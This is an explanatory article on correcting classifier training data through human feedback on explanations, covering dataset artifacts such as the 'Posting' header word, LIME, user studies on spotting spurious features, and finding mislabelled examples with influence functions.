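# Correcting training data from human feedback on explanations: relabelling, removing spurious words and adding counterexamples

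## How accidents in a dataset mislead a model, and where people can step in

In supervised classification, a branch of machine learning, a model learns to sort inputs into categories from examples that people have already sorted. These examples (emails, film reviews, medical scans) are the training data, and each one's category is its label. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into a prediction, so that its predictions match the labels as often as possible. Developers then measure accuracy on examples they kept out of training. This procedure doesn't distinguish a good reason for a label from any other pattern that occurs with it. If all the spam in the training data happens to come from one mail server, the server's name is as useful to the model as anything in the messages, and probably more useful.

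A label error is a wrong label, such as spam marked as legitimate mail. A dataset artifact, such as the server name, is a pattern that comes from how people collected or labelled the data and not from the task itself. Artifacts produce spurious correlations, which are links between an input feature and the label that hold in the training data even though the feature is not a reason for the label. A careful reader can catch a label error by looking at one example, but an artifact can run through a dataset in which every label is right, because it depends on how often a feature appears with each label.

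### The word "Posting"

Researchers who want a dataset with many artifacts often use 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts to internet discussion groups. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, reviewed fifteen studies in which explanations helped people repair language-processing models, and five of those studies used 20 Newsgroups.

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier of the period, to tell posts on atheism from posts on Christianity by their words. It classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. This figure is its held-out accuracy, which is measured on unseen examples that come from the same source as the training data and share its artifacts. They then looked at an explanation, which is any output that shows a person what a model's prediction rested on. Here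 it was a short list of words with scores. The words that counted for one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which were left over from message headers.

"Posting" occurs in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class. The word alone cannot account for the classifier's 94% accuracy. If the classes were equal in size, a rule that answered "atheism" for every post with the word and "Christianity" for every other post would be right about 72% of the time. Ribeiro and colleagues found that, even without the headers, the classifier used other accidental cues, such as the names of people who posted a lot.

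Held-out accuracy could not have exposed any of this, since the unseen posts had the same headers and the same prolific authors. That requires a shifted test, which uses data where the artifact is absent, random or reversed. Ribeiro and colleagues built one from 1,638 web pages, half about atheism and half about Christianity. The classifier scored 57.3% on them, where guessing would give 50%. They also trained a version on posts with many of the suspect features removed. It scored 69.0% on the web pages and 88.6% on held-out posts. Anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the original classifier, which did worse on the web pages.

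The 11.7-point gap between the two classifiers on the same web pages is better evidence of the artifact's effect than the fall from 94.0% to 57.3%, because web pages differ from newsgroup posts in more than their headers. The cleaned classifier also lost almost 20 points.

The problem also occurs in models other than old text classifiers. In *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) mention image models that rely on watermarks, and list COVID-19 diagnosis among the applications where such faults can do harm.

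### Annotation artifacts in natural language inference

In natural language inference, the other standard case, the artifacts are in how people write, which makes them harder to see than headers. The model is given a premise and a hypothesis and has to predict whether the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise (entailment), might be true (neutral) or is definitely not true (contradiction). Suppose the premise describes a woman who sells bamboo sticks and is talking to two men on a loading dock. This entails that at least three people are on the dock, is neutral on whether she sells the sticks to provide for her family, and contradicts the hypothesis that she takes no money for them.

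Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI (2015) and MultiNLI (2018), two large datasets of such pairs. They were given a premise and asked to write one hypothesis of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Because the task makes no sense without the premise, the classifier should have done about as well as always giving the most common answer, which yields 34.3% on SNLI and roughly 35% on MultiNLI. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, and 53.9% and 52.3% on the two MultiNLI test sets.

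To find out which words gave the labels away, they computed the pointwise mutual information of each word and class:

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / ( p(word) × p(class) ) ]

The value is zero when word and class are independent and increases as they occur together more often than chance would predict. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were associated with contradiction, perhaps because negating a sentence is the quickest way to contradict it. Modifiers and clauses of purpose or cause were associated with neutral hypotheses, and generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" with entailment. Length was also associated with class, as half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more tokens (words and punctuation marks) were neutral. Of the entailed hypotheses, 8.8% used only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

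The instructions given to SNLI's workers may be partly to blame. They included an example about two dogs running through a field, with an entailed hypothesis that mentioned animals outdoors and a neutral one that had puppies running to catch a stick. Gururangan and colleagues think this example probably primed the workers.

To test how much full models, which see both sentences, relied on these clues, Gururangan and colleagues split the test data into examples the hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and examples it got wrong ("hard"). The strongest of the three models they tried scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. The drop is large, but 72.7% is still far better than guessing among three classes, so the model had learned something besides the artifacts.

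Throwing out the easy examples can create new artifacts. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no", for instance, leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it becomes a misleading cue for those labels instead. A model can also learn useful things from some of the easy examples, such as that a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing the artifacts across labels instead of removing the examples, and several of the methods for changing data are attempts to do this.

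These results are for models from 2018, but the artifacts persist, even when a language model writes the hypotheses. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers trained on SNLI scored higher on hypotheses written by GPT-4 than on SNLI's own. A classifier built on BERT, a pretrained language model, scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses and 72% on SNLI's, while a simple word-counting classifier scored 82% and 64%. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) found that the same negation words signal contradiction in SNLI itself.

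Dataset makers now use the hypothesis-only test as a check. For *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, two language models that received only the hypothesis had F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) between about 21% and 29%, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing. These scores are only partly reassuring, because the models may not have first trained on the dataset's own hypotheses. If they hadn't, they could not have learned its quirks, and the test was less strict than the one from 2018.

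### Explanation, feedback, update

Anyone who knows a little about religion can see that the word "Posting" has nothing to do with it. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni call methods that use such knowledge "explanation-based human debugging" and describe them as a three-step loop. Developers show people an explanation of what the model relied on, the people say what is wrong with it, and the developers, or a routine they wrote beforehand, use the answers to update the model. The loop can then repeat with new explanations. The feedback may come from the developers themselves, but a classifier of medical records probably needs doctors, and the developers of an email program can ask its users. The "bugs" that the loop is meant to fix include spurious correlations and label errors.

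An update can change the model's parameters, its training data or the training process.

Changing the model's parameters is the most direct way to step in. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, built EluciDebug, a program that sorted messages into two folders with a naive Bayes classifier, which uses how often each word occurs in each class. Users saw a bar for every important word and could drag it up or down. When they dragged a bar up, the program added imaginary occurrences of the word to that class, and the predictions changed at once, without a new training run.

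In their experiment, 77 people had half an hour to teach the program to tell hockey messages from baseball messages, starting from ten labelled examples. People who saw explanations and could adjust words reached an average F1 score of 0.85 out of 1, compared with 0.77 for those who could only label messages. But when the researchers rebuilt the classifiers using every word in the labelled messages as a feature, the group with explanations scored 0.87 and the label-only group scored 0.94. The label-only group had labelled 182 messages on average and the other group 47, so feedback on words helped more per action, but the larger number of labels led to a higher score in the rebuilt classifiers. The method also needs a model whose parameters a person can read, which excludes large neural networks.

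Changing the training process means leaving the examples alone and altering what training rewards. In the usual version, which Hartmann and Sonntag (2022), in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, set out, a person marks how much each word ought to matter. Training then minimises

L = L_CLS + Σ dist(aᵢ, âᵢ)

where L_CLS is the ordinary penalty for wrong predictions, aᵢ is the person's score for word i and âᵢ is the score that the model's explanation gives it. A model that gets the label right by way of "Posting" now pays for it. Other versions switch off internal features that people judge irrelevant and train the model again with what remains.

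Changing the training data is the route that concerns us from here on. It is also the commonest: by the tabulation of Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, eleven of their fifteen studies took it, a few in combination with another. Its appeal is that it is supposed to work with any model, however complex. They list these forms of it:

- correcting training examples that have the wrong label (relabelling);
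- giving labels, not all of them reliable, to examples that had none;
- removing irrelevant words from the input texts (word removal), as crowd workers did for the newsgroup classifier of Ribeiro and colleagues;
- creating additional training examples that weaken an artifact, for instance copies in which an irrelevant part changes and the label stays (label-preserving counterexamples).

Another form is the counterfactual revision, in which someone rewrites an example as little as possible so that a different label becomes correct.

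When these surveys appeared, researchers did not yet know whether changing the data worked better than the alternatives. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni knew of no study that tested which technique suits which task or model, and a year later Hartmann and Sonntag found almost no work that compared ways of learning from human explanations.

### Where the idea came from

Hartmann and Sonntag say that early studies asked people for reasons as well as labels in order to get a better model from the same number of examples. They cite work by Godbole and colleagues from 2004 as an early case.

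Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, worked with film reviews. An annotator highlighted the phrases that made a review positive or negative, which they called rationales. For each review x they then made contrast copies v, each with one highlighted phrase deleted, and required the classifier to be less sure of the copy than of the original. For a positive review and a linear classifier with weights w, the requirement reads

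w·x − w·v ≥ µ

where µ is the margin they wanted between the two. Dividing by µ turns this into an ordinary constraint on an artificial example, (x − v)/µ, so they could add such examples to the training set and run standard software. Accuracy at the largest training size rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. Marking rationales took most annotators about twice as long as labelling alone, so the fair comparison is with a larger set of plain labels and not with the same set.

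Annotators use a rationale to show what ought to matter. These annotators never saw what the classifier was using, so they would have had no reason to object to a header word. The practice of showing people what a classifier uses so that they can correct it came from research on human-computer interaction. In *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues had people think aloud to learn how end users might advise a learning system. They went on to run three experiments on feedback richer than "right" or "wrong" in *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems* (2009).

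*Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010) gave its name to an exchange in which a program shows how it reached a decision and the user explains where the reasoning went wrong. Kulesza and colleagues objected that users of a spam filter can tell it that it made a mistake but not why the decision was wrong. Teso and colleagues regard this as the first framework to explicitly use explanations in interactive machine learning, and EluciDebug was developed from it.

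### A small corpus for the arithmetic

Real datasets have so many artifacts that the effect of a single fix is hard to see. This example therefore uses an invented corpus of 200 correctly labelled posts, 100 about atheism and 100 about Christianity. One header word appears in 40 of the atheism posts and in no others.

| | Atheism | Christianity | Share that is atheism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with the header word | 40 | 0 | 100% |
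| Posts without it | 60 | 100 | 37.5% |
| All posts | 100 | 100 | 50% |

The chance of "atheism" given the word is 40 / (40 + 0), or 100%. In the formula for pointwise mutual information, the ratio inside the logarithm is 0.2 / (0.2 × 0.5) = 2, the highest value possible for a class that makes up half the data. The word's absence is informative too, because it lowers the chance of "atheism" from 50% to 37.5%.

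Suppose a model learns only this word, and predicts atheism for posts that contain it and Christianity for the rest. On unseen posts with the same proportions, it gets 40 atheism posts and all 100 Christianity posts right, so its held-out accuracy is 70%. On a shifted test without the word, it always predicts Christianity and scores 50%. If the test reverses the artifact, so that the word appears in 40 Christianity posts and no atheism posts, the model gets only the other 60 Christianity posts right, and its accuracy falls to 30%.

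The 100% in the top row would be 50%, the same as for the whole corpus, if the word had no connection with the label.

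## What people are shown, and what they can say in reply

Someone who trains a model on the 200 posts has no reason to count how often the header word occurs in each class until an explanation draws their attention to it. The form of the explanation then limits what they can say about the word.

### How LIME scores the words of a text

The scored words that exposed "Posting" came from LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the same paper. LIME is a kind of feature attribution, which means that it scores each part of an input by its contribution to the prediction. It doesn't use the model's parameters and only needs to run the model on new inputs, so it works with any classifier. To explain the prediction for one text x, it goes through four steps:

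1. It represents the text as a row of ones, one for each distinct word. A copy of the text with some words deleted is the same row with some zeros in it, written z′.
2. It makes thousands of these copies by deleting words at random, and runs the model f on each copy z to get the probability of the class in question.
3. It gives each copy a weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Copies close to the original count most.
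4. It fits a linear model g that predicts f(z) from the zeros and ones and uses at most K words. The weights of those words are the explanation.

The linear model is the one that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), with L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · ( f(z) − g(z′) )²

The first term is large when g reproduces the model's behaviour poorly near this text. The second, Ω(g), is zero if g uses K words or fewer and infinite if it uses more, which keeps the explanation short enough to read. Trying every set of K words would take too long, so LIME chooses the words with Lasso, a regression method that pushes most weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares. For images, LIME greys out patches of similar neighbouring pixels, which take the place of words.

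Suppose the model has learned only the header word from the example corpus, and outputs 1 for atheism when the word is present and 0 when it isn't. For a post that contains the word, copies that keep it get 1 and copies that lose it get 0, whatever else LIME deletes. A linear model with a weight of 1 on the header word and 0 on everything else fits perfectly, so the explanation is that one word. For a post without the word, every copy gets 0, so every weight is 0. The word's absence decided the prediction, but LIME can't show this because it only deletes words. The explanation is empty for 160 of the 200 posts.

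To test whether the scores can be trusted, Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to simple classifiers that used at most ten words per text, where they knew which words mattered. LIME recovered over 90% of those words on average. But they acknowledge that a more complicated model may not behave linearly even close to a single text. Some causes also can't be expressed as words or patches, such as the sepia tone that leads a model to class photographs as "retro".

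Because the deletions are random, the scores can also change from one run to the next. To deal with this, Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, ran LIME ten times and kept the components that came up most often.

### Which predictions to explain

Each LIME explanation covers one prediction, and nobody will read thousands of them. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore set a budget B, the number of explanations a person is willing to read, and chose examples that together show as many of the important words as possible.

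Let Wᵢⱼ be the size of word j's weight in the explanation of post i. The word's overall importance is Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ), which grows with the number of explanations it appears in. The coverage of a set of posts V is then

c(V) = the sum of Iⱼ over all words j that appear in at least one explanation in V

The procedure starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the post that raises coverage most, until it has B posts. A post whose explanation contains only words already covered adds nothing, so the reader isn't given the same explanation twice. This doesn't always find the best set, but its coverage is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible.

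In the example corpus, the header word has a weight of 1 in 40 explanations and no other word has any weight. Its importance is √40, or about 6.3, and the first post the procedure chooses is certain to contain it. Ten posts picked at random would miss it about 10% of the time. If only four posts had the word, ten random posts would miss it about 81% of the time. The procedure would still find it in this corpus, but in a real model hundreds of other words also have weight, and the ten chosen posts could easily leave out a rare one.

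Over three rounds of cleaning the newsgroup classifier, crowd workers removed an average of 200 words when the procedure chose their examples and 157 when the examples were random. Choosing examples well probably matters for any kind of feedback on single predictions, and most of the studies reviewed by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni collected feedback of this kind.

Some of those studies explained only the model's wrong predictions. This makes sense for finding bad labels, but in the example corpus it would miss the artifact, which is visible only in explanations of correct predictions. The 60 mistakes are all atheism posts without the header word, so all 60 explanations are empty.

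### What each explanation lets people answer

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni observe that the form of an explanation goes some way towards fixing the form of the feedback, which in turn shapes the update. The main pairings in their survey are these:

| What the person sees | What they can answer | What developers can do with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Words with scores | "This word is irrelevant", or a different score | Delete the word, add altered copies of the text, or change the model's parameters |
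| Training examples with high influence, an estimate of how much each one changed the model's loss on the example in question | "This label is wrong", or a rating of how relevant the example is | Correct the label, or add new examples |
| Replacement rules, which are small rewordings that change the prediction | Accept or reject the rule | Add reworded copies with the same label |
| Features inside a neural network, drawn as word clouds | "This feature is irrelevant" | Switch the feature off and train again |

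Six of the fifteen studies asked people about words and six asked about labels, with two of them asking about both. These answers are easy to give and to turn into changes, but they leave out the person's reasons. One study, by Yao and colleagues, also asked for reasons, and giving these takes more skill than crossing out a word. For example, a person correcting a hate-speech classifier could write that when "dumb" comes directly before a hateful word, the scores of both words should go up.

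According to the survey, Stumpf and colleagues found that keywords and rules were easier to understand than similar training examples, but that some users couldn't see why a missing word would make a model more certain. Adding absent words to LIME's output might therefore not help much with the 160 empty explanations.

In CAIPI, the interactive training method that Teso and Kersting proposed, a person checks both the model's prediction and its explanation. If both are right, they do nothing. If the prediction is wrong, they give the correct label. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, they mark the parts that the model shouldn't treat as relevant. They can't point out something the model overlooked, and CAIPI doesn't ask them to correct the explanation of a wrong prediction. In the example corpus, people can therefore object to the header word only in the 40 atheism posts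 that contain it. They give only labels for the other 60 atheism posts, and no feedback on the 100 Christianity posts.

People seem willing to give feedback. In their survey, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cite studies in which participants disliked being repeatedly asked for labels and wanted to say more once they had seen explanations. The effect on trust is less clear. Smith-Renner and colleagues found that a chance to give feedback restored some of the trust people lost when they saw explanations of a poor model, but Honeycutt and colleagues found that giving feedback lowered trust whether or not the system improved. Partly for this reason, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend asking developers or experts for feedback before asking end users.

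### Whether people notice a bad reason

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

In a test of LIME, 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning saw ten predictions from a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. Eight predictions were correct. The two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, first without explanations and then with LIME's highlighted patches. Three independent evaluators judged whether each answer mentioned the snow.

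| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but some of it may have come from the students answering the same questions about the same photographs a second time. No comparison group did this without explanations. Almost half of the students had also thought of the snow before they saw the explanations, helped by two well-chosen examples of the model's mistakes.

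Teso and Kersting ran a smaller test with 17 undergraduates and a made-up task. An image of nine black or white squares was positive if both top corners were white, and the students knew this rule. They watched three sessions in which a model learned from labels over five rounds. Every session used the same images and predictions, with the first three predictions wrong and the last two right. The first session had no explanations, while the other two had explanations that highlighted squares in the image. The highlighted squares matched the rule from the fourth round on in the second session, but never in the third.

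Without explanations, 35% of the students (six people) believed that the model had learned the right rule. That rose to 65% (eleven) when the explanations converged on the rule and fell to 12% (two) when they didn't. The share who thought the model had learned to classify images correctly was 65% without explanations, 77% when they converged and 29% when they didn't, although the model's predictions stayed the same.

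This is decent evidence that people will distrust a model that is right for the wrong reason, provided they already know the right reason. We learn less from it about correction, because the students in both experiments only gave opinions. They didn't mark any patch or square as irrelevant, and nobody trained a model on their answers.

### Errors in the corrections

The corrections people give tend to be incomplete. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report that Ghai and colleagues found people comment only on the few features that differ most from what they expected. People, especially those without technical training, were also bad at saying how much a feature's weight should change. Asking people to mark a feature as irrelevant is probably safer than asking them for a number, though it gives less information.

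*Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020) found that explanations can also make the labels worse. In the study, 36 crowd workers helped train a model to predict whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. One group only gave labels, a second saw the model's prediction first, and a third saw the prediction with a bar chart of the five features that contributed most to it.

The bar chart helped workers who had done well in practice trials label more accurately than the prediction alone did. It made those who had done badly less accurate and more likely to agree with the model when it was wrong. This evidence is tentative, since each group had only twelve workers and the p-value for the effect on wrong agreement was 0.05. The models' accuracy didn't differ between the groups. Explanations that a language model writes in full sentences could be more or less persuasive than bar charts.

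People can also make the opposite mistake and reject a strange word that is useful. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, picked words that predicted the sentiment of a text in an unintuitive way. Without help, participants correctly judged which sentiment a word predicted 50% of the time, and whether the model should rely on it 25% of the time, both no better than guessing. They did significantly better when they could see how often the word occurred with each label.

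Counts like these would be misleading for an artifact. The header word appears in 40 atheism posts and none from the other class, which would look like an excellent reason to keep it. People need the counts to recognise that an odd-looking clue is a good one, but they have to disregard them to reject an artifact that predicts the label well.

Agreement between people is only partial evidence that their feedback is right. Of the 200 or so words that crowd workers removed from the newsgroup classifier, at least half of the workers had selected 174, and all of them had selected 68. Ribeiro and colleagues take this as a sign that the workers were converging on similar, correct models. The overlap suggests that most removals weren't one person's whim, and Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend pooling feedback to guard against such whims. But pooling won't correct a mistake about a word that everyone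 shares.

### Sensible fixes that don't add up

A model may not improve even if each correction looks reasonable. In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) asked 25 people with machine-learning experience to improve a classifier of film reviews. Each person judged 56 words, one at a time. For each word, they saw ten snippets of text and the model's F1 scores with and without the word, measured on a development set of 100 reviews. If they called the word irrelevant, the system removed it and retrained the model.

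Participants removed 28 words on average. About 14 of these were also words to remove according to the scores, hardly more than the 13 expected if participants had ignored the scores. They relied mostly on their own sense of how positive or negative a word was, which influenced their decisions roughly three times as much as the scores did.

The average F1 score rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on the development set but fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on 2,500 other reviews. The improvement people saw on their screens therefore didn't carry over to other reviews, though the experiment doesn't show that they made the models worse, because the drop isn't statistically significant (p = 0.23). Wu and colleagues also simulated such decisions on a larger scale and found a small but reliable loss with samples of 5,000 texts and a gain with samples of 500.

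I read Wu and colleagues' result as a reason not to tune a model word by word while watching a score on a small sample, rather than as evidence about whether removing artifacts helps. The 2,500 reviews came from the same source as the training data, so they measured held-out accuracy. The cleaned newsgroup classifier also looked worse than the original on that measure, though it did much better on web pages. Wu and colleagues' participants also had no known artifact to find.

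A related problem arises when people base their opinions on the same data the model learned from. Suppose a word occurs in several positive reviews by chance. The model learns it, the explanation displays it, and a person who has just read those reviews confirms that it matters. The system then treats one coincidence as two pieces of evidence. *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (Daee, Peltola and colleagues, 2017) describes a correction that models how much of a person's answer came from the data they had seen. The correction improved predictions in a study with 48 participants.

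### Artifacts nobody suspects

The students who looked at wolves could see the snow, and anyone can read the word "Posting". In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested what happens when people don't know what to look for. They planted artifacts in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. Two were visible, a hospital tag and a pattern of stripes, and the third was a slight blur in the background. They called a model faulty if adding the artifact to an image changed its prediction to the artifact's class more than 85% of the time, and sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

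They then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely would not recommend for use) to 5 (definitely would). About half of the participants had trained a model before. Some knew that there might be artifacts and the others didn't. They saw one of three kinds of explanation, or only the predictions. SmoothGrad produces a heat map of important pixels. TCAV scores how much a class depends on a concept, such as stripes, for which somebody has to supply example images. The third kind was a ranking of training images by influence. The median ratings were:

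| | Faulty model, not warned | Faulty model, warned | Sound model, not warned | Sound model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influence | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Only participants who were warned and saw TCAV scores clearly rejected the faulty model. Among participants who weren't warned, all three kinds of explanation still lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3, while the sound model's rating stayed at 4 with SmoothGrad and TCAV. People may have sensed that something was wrong without being able to say what. That isn't enough for feedback, which requires them to name what should change.

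These methods can reveal a spurious feature only if someone already suspects it or it appears in the example being examined. TCAV can't test a concept that nobody has thought of. A ranking of training images reveals the hospital tag only if the image being examined also has a tag. Heat maps highlighted the tag when it was present, but not the blur, and on images without any artifact they gave little sign that a model was faulty. The 160 posts with empty explanations show the same problem in text. Header words are relatively easy to catch because they appear in ordinary examples and a list of words shows them explicitly.

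*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to score how well any explanation method detects an artifact that nobody has specified, and reaches the more optimistic conclusion that some methods may be effective. The score is useful for comparing methods, but a person may not recognise an artifact even when the explanation contains a detectable trace of it.

People who already suspect a particular spurious feature run a different risk, that of reporting a fault the model doesn't have. On the hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues compared heat maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the hospital tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. Maps from models that relied on the tag scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method. Maps from models that didn't rely on it still scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so someone who already suspected the tag could easily take one of these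 maps as confirmation.

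## Correcting wrong labels

Judging a label is easier than judging a feature. Anyone who reads a post about the Gospels can see which class it belongs to, without knowing how the model works. The hard part of relabelling is finding the wrong labels. Suppose 415 of 4,147 emails, about 10%, have the wrong label. Someone who checks 415 emails chosen at random will find about 40 of the errors and spend most of the time confirming correct labels.

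The trained model can provide a better order, because a wrong label usually conflicts with what the model learned from the other examples. One measure of this conflict is influence, the estimated effect of a training example on the model's loss. The loss is the penalty for a prediction, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the label.

### The influence of one example

The direct way to measure an example's effect is to delete it, train again and see what changes. For the emails, this leave-one-out retraining would take 4,147 training runs. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapts a formula from robust statistics to estimate the effect from a single trained model.

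Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z of a model with parameters θ. Training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise R(θ), the average loss over all n training examples. The formula then follows in four steps:

1. Give z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + ε·L(z, θ). The best parameters move from θ̂ to θ̂ + Δ.
2. The slope at a minimum is zero, so ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0, where ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each parameter.
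3. For a small move, ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) is about HΔ. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Ignoring smaller terms gives Δ ≈ −ε·H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
4. This move changes the loss on a test example by about ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀΔ. Dividing by ε gives the influence:

I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The training gradient, on the right, describes how the loss on z changes with the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts this into a change in the parameters, which is small in directions where moving them would sharply increase the loss on the other examples. The test gradient converts the parameter change into a change in test loss. If the result is positive, giving z more weight makes the test prediction worse. Deleting z is equivalent to changing its weight by −1/n, so it changes the test loss by about −I/n.

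The Hessian H has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a large network it is far too big to invert. Koh and Liang approximate the product of H⁻¹ and the test gradient without forming H explicitly, then multiply the result by each training gradient.

### Self-influence and the order of checking

Checking labels doesn't require a test example. Putting z in both places and reversing the sign gives its self-influence:

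s(z) = ∇L(z, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Divided by n, this score estimates how much the loss on z would rise if z were removed from the training data. The score is low when other examples already support the label, and high when the model fits the label largely because it trained on z. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, explain that mislabelled examples tend to score high because the model has to adjust to fit them.

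For logistic regression, a simple classifier that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, Koh and Liang's formula reduces to

s(z) = q² · xᵀH⁻¹x

where x is the email's list of word counts and q is the probability that the model gives to the opposite label. The first factor rises with the loss. The second is large for emails with unusual wording, since few other emails hold the relevant parameters in place. Of two emails with the same loss, the more unusual one therefore gets the higher score. This is the only difference between ranking by self-influence and ranking by loss in this kind of model.

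The whole procedure is short:

1. Train a model on the data as they are and score every training example.
2. Sort the examples by score, with the highest first.
3. Have a person read down the list as far as time allows, correcting the wrong labels and leaving the others alone.
4. Train again on the corrected data, and repeat with new scores if there is time.

Reviewers should probably decide on a label before they see the model's prediction or an explanation of it. In the income experiment described earlier, bar charts of important features made the weaker workers more likely to agree with the model when it was wrong.

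### Tests with planted errors

Researchers usually test such rankings by planting errors, so that they know which labels are wrong. Koh and Liang used 4,147 training emails from the Enron spam dataset and a logistic regression classifier that saw which words each email contained. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of the emails and simulated a reviewer who checked emails in order and corrected every flipped label. They repeated this 40 times with different flips. Ranking by self-influence let the reviewer find the flipped labels and restore accuracy on 1,035 test emails after fewer checks than ranking by highest loss or checking at random.

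The simulated reviewer never made a mistake, so the experiment measures only how well the examples were ordered for review. It is also an easy case for the formula because the loss of a regularised logistic regression has a single lowest point, as the derivation assumes, and randomly flipped labels rarely resemble anything else in the data.

*Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels* (Khanna, Kim and colleagues, 2018) set aside 500 correctly labelled emails, then made the Enron test harder by flipping 20% of the labels. Its method searches for the training emails responsible for the classifier's mistakes on those 500. It chooses them as a set to avoid repeatedly picking emails that account for the same mistakes. It fixed more flipped labels than self-influence for the same number of checks, and test accuracy was also higher. Some of that advantage may come from the 500 correctly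 labelled emails. Every method trained on them, but self-influence didn't give them any special role in its ranking.

In a more recent test, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026, *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*) put all the errors in one class. They took the fours and nines from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and relabelled 20% of the nines as fours. They scored each training image by its average influence on the test images that the model got wrong, so the method needs a test set with reliable labels. At a suitable threshold, the scores flagged almost 90% of the flipped images and only 0.40% of the others. About 1,190 of the 11,791 images were flipped, so this means roughly 1,070 correct alarms and 40 false ones. Someone with real data wouldn't know in advance where to set the threshold, but with such a clear gap between the two groups, this would hardly matter.

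The gap was much narrower on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays. Jørgensen and her co-authors flipped 20% of the positive labels for pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. Scans with flipped labels still tended to score higher, but many of the others also scored high. Three of the ten most harmful training images for one misclassified X-ray had flipped labels, compared with all ten for one misclassified digit.

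Jørgensen and colleagues consider three in ten better than chance, but the evidence is weak. If a fifth of all training scans had flipped labels, ten random scans would include at least three of them about 32% of the time. The true share was smaller, because only positive scans had their labels flipped. If it was one in ten, the probability would be about 7%. That would be stronger evidence, but it would still come from a single X-ray. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that the model may not have learned the X-rays well, and that using only the network's last layer for the Hessian may have made the scores less reliable. Some of the high-scoring unflipped scans could also have been mislabelled from the start.

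### Neural networks

The drop from digits to X-rays fits a wider problem with influence in neural networks. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compared the formula with actual leave-one-out retraining. The two agreed well for logistic regression and poorly for neural networks. They traced most of the disagreement to three causes:

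- The formula starts from the trained parameters, while retraining starts from scratch and may end at a different solution.
- In practice, people add a damping term to the Hessian so that they can invert it, and this keeps the estimated parameters close to the old ones.
- Training often stops before it reaches a minimum, so retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.

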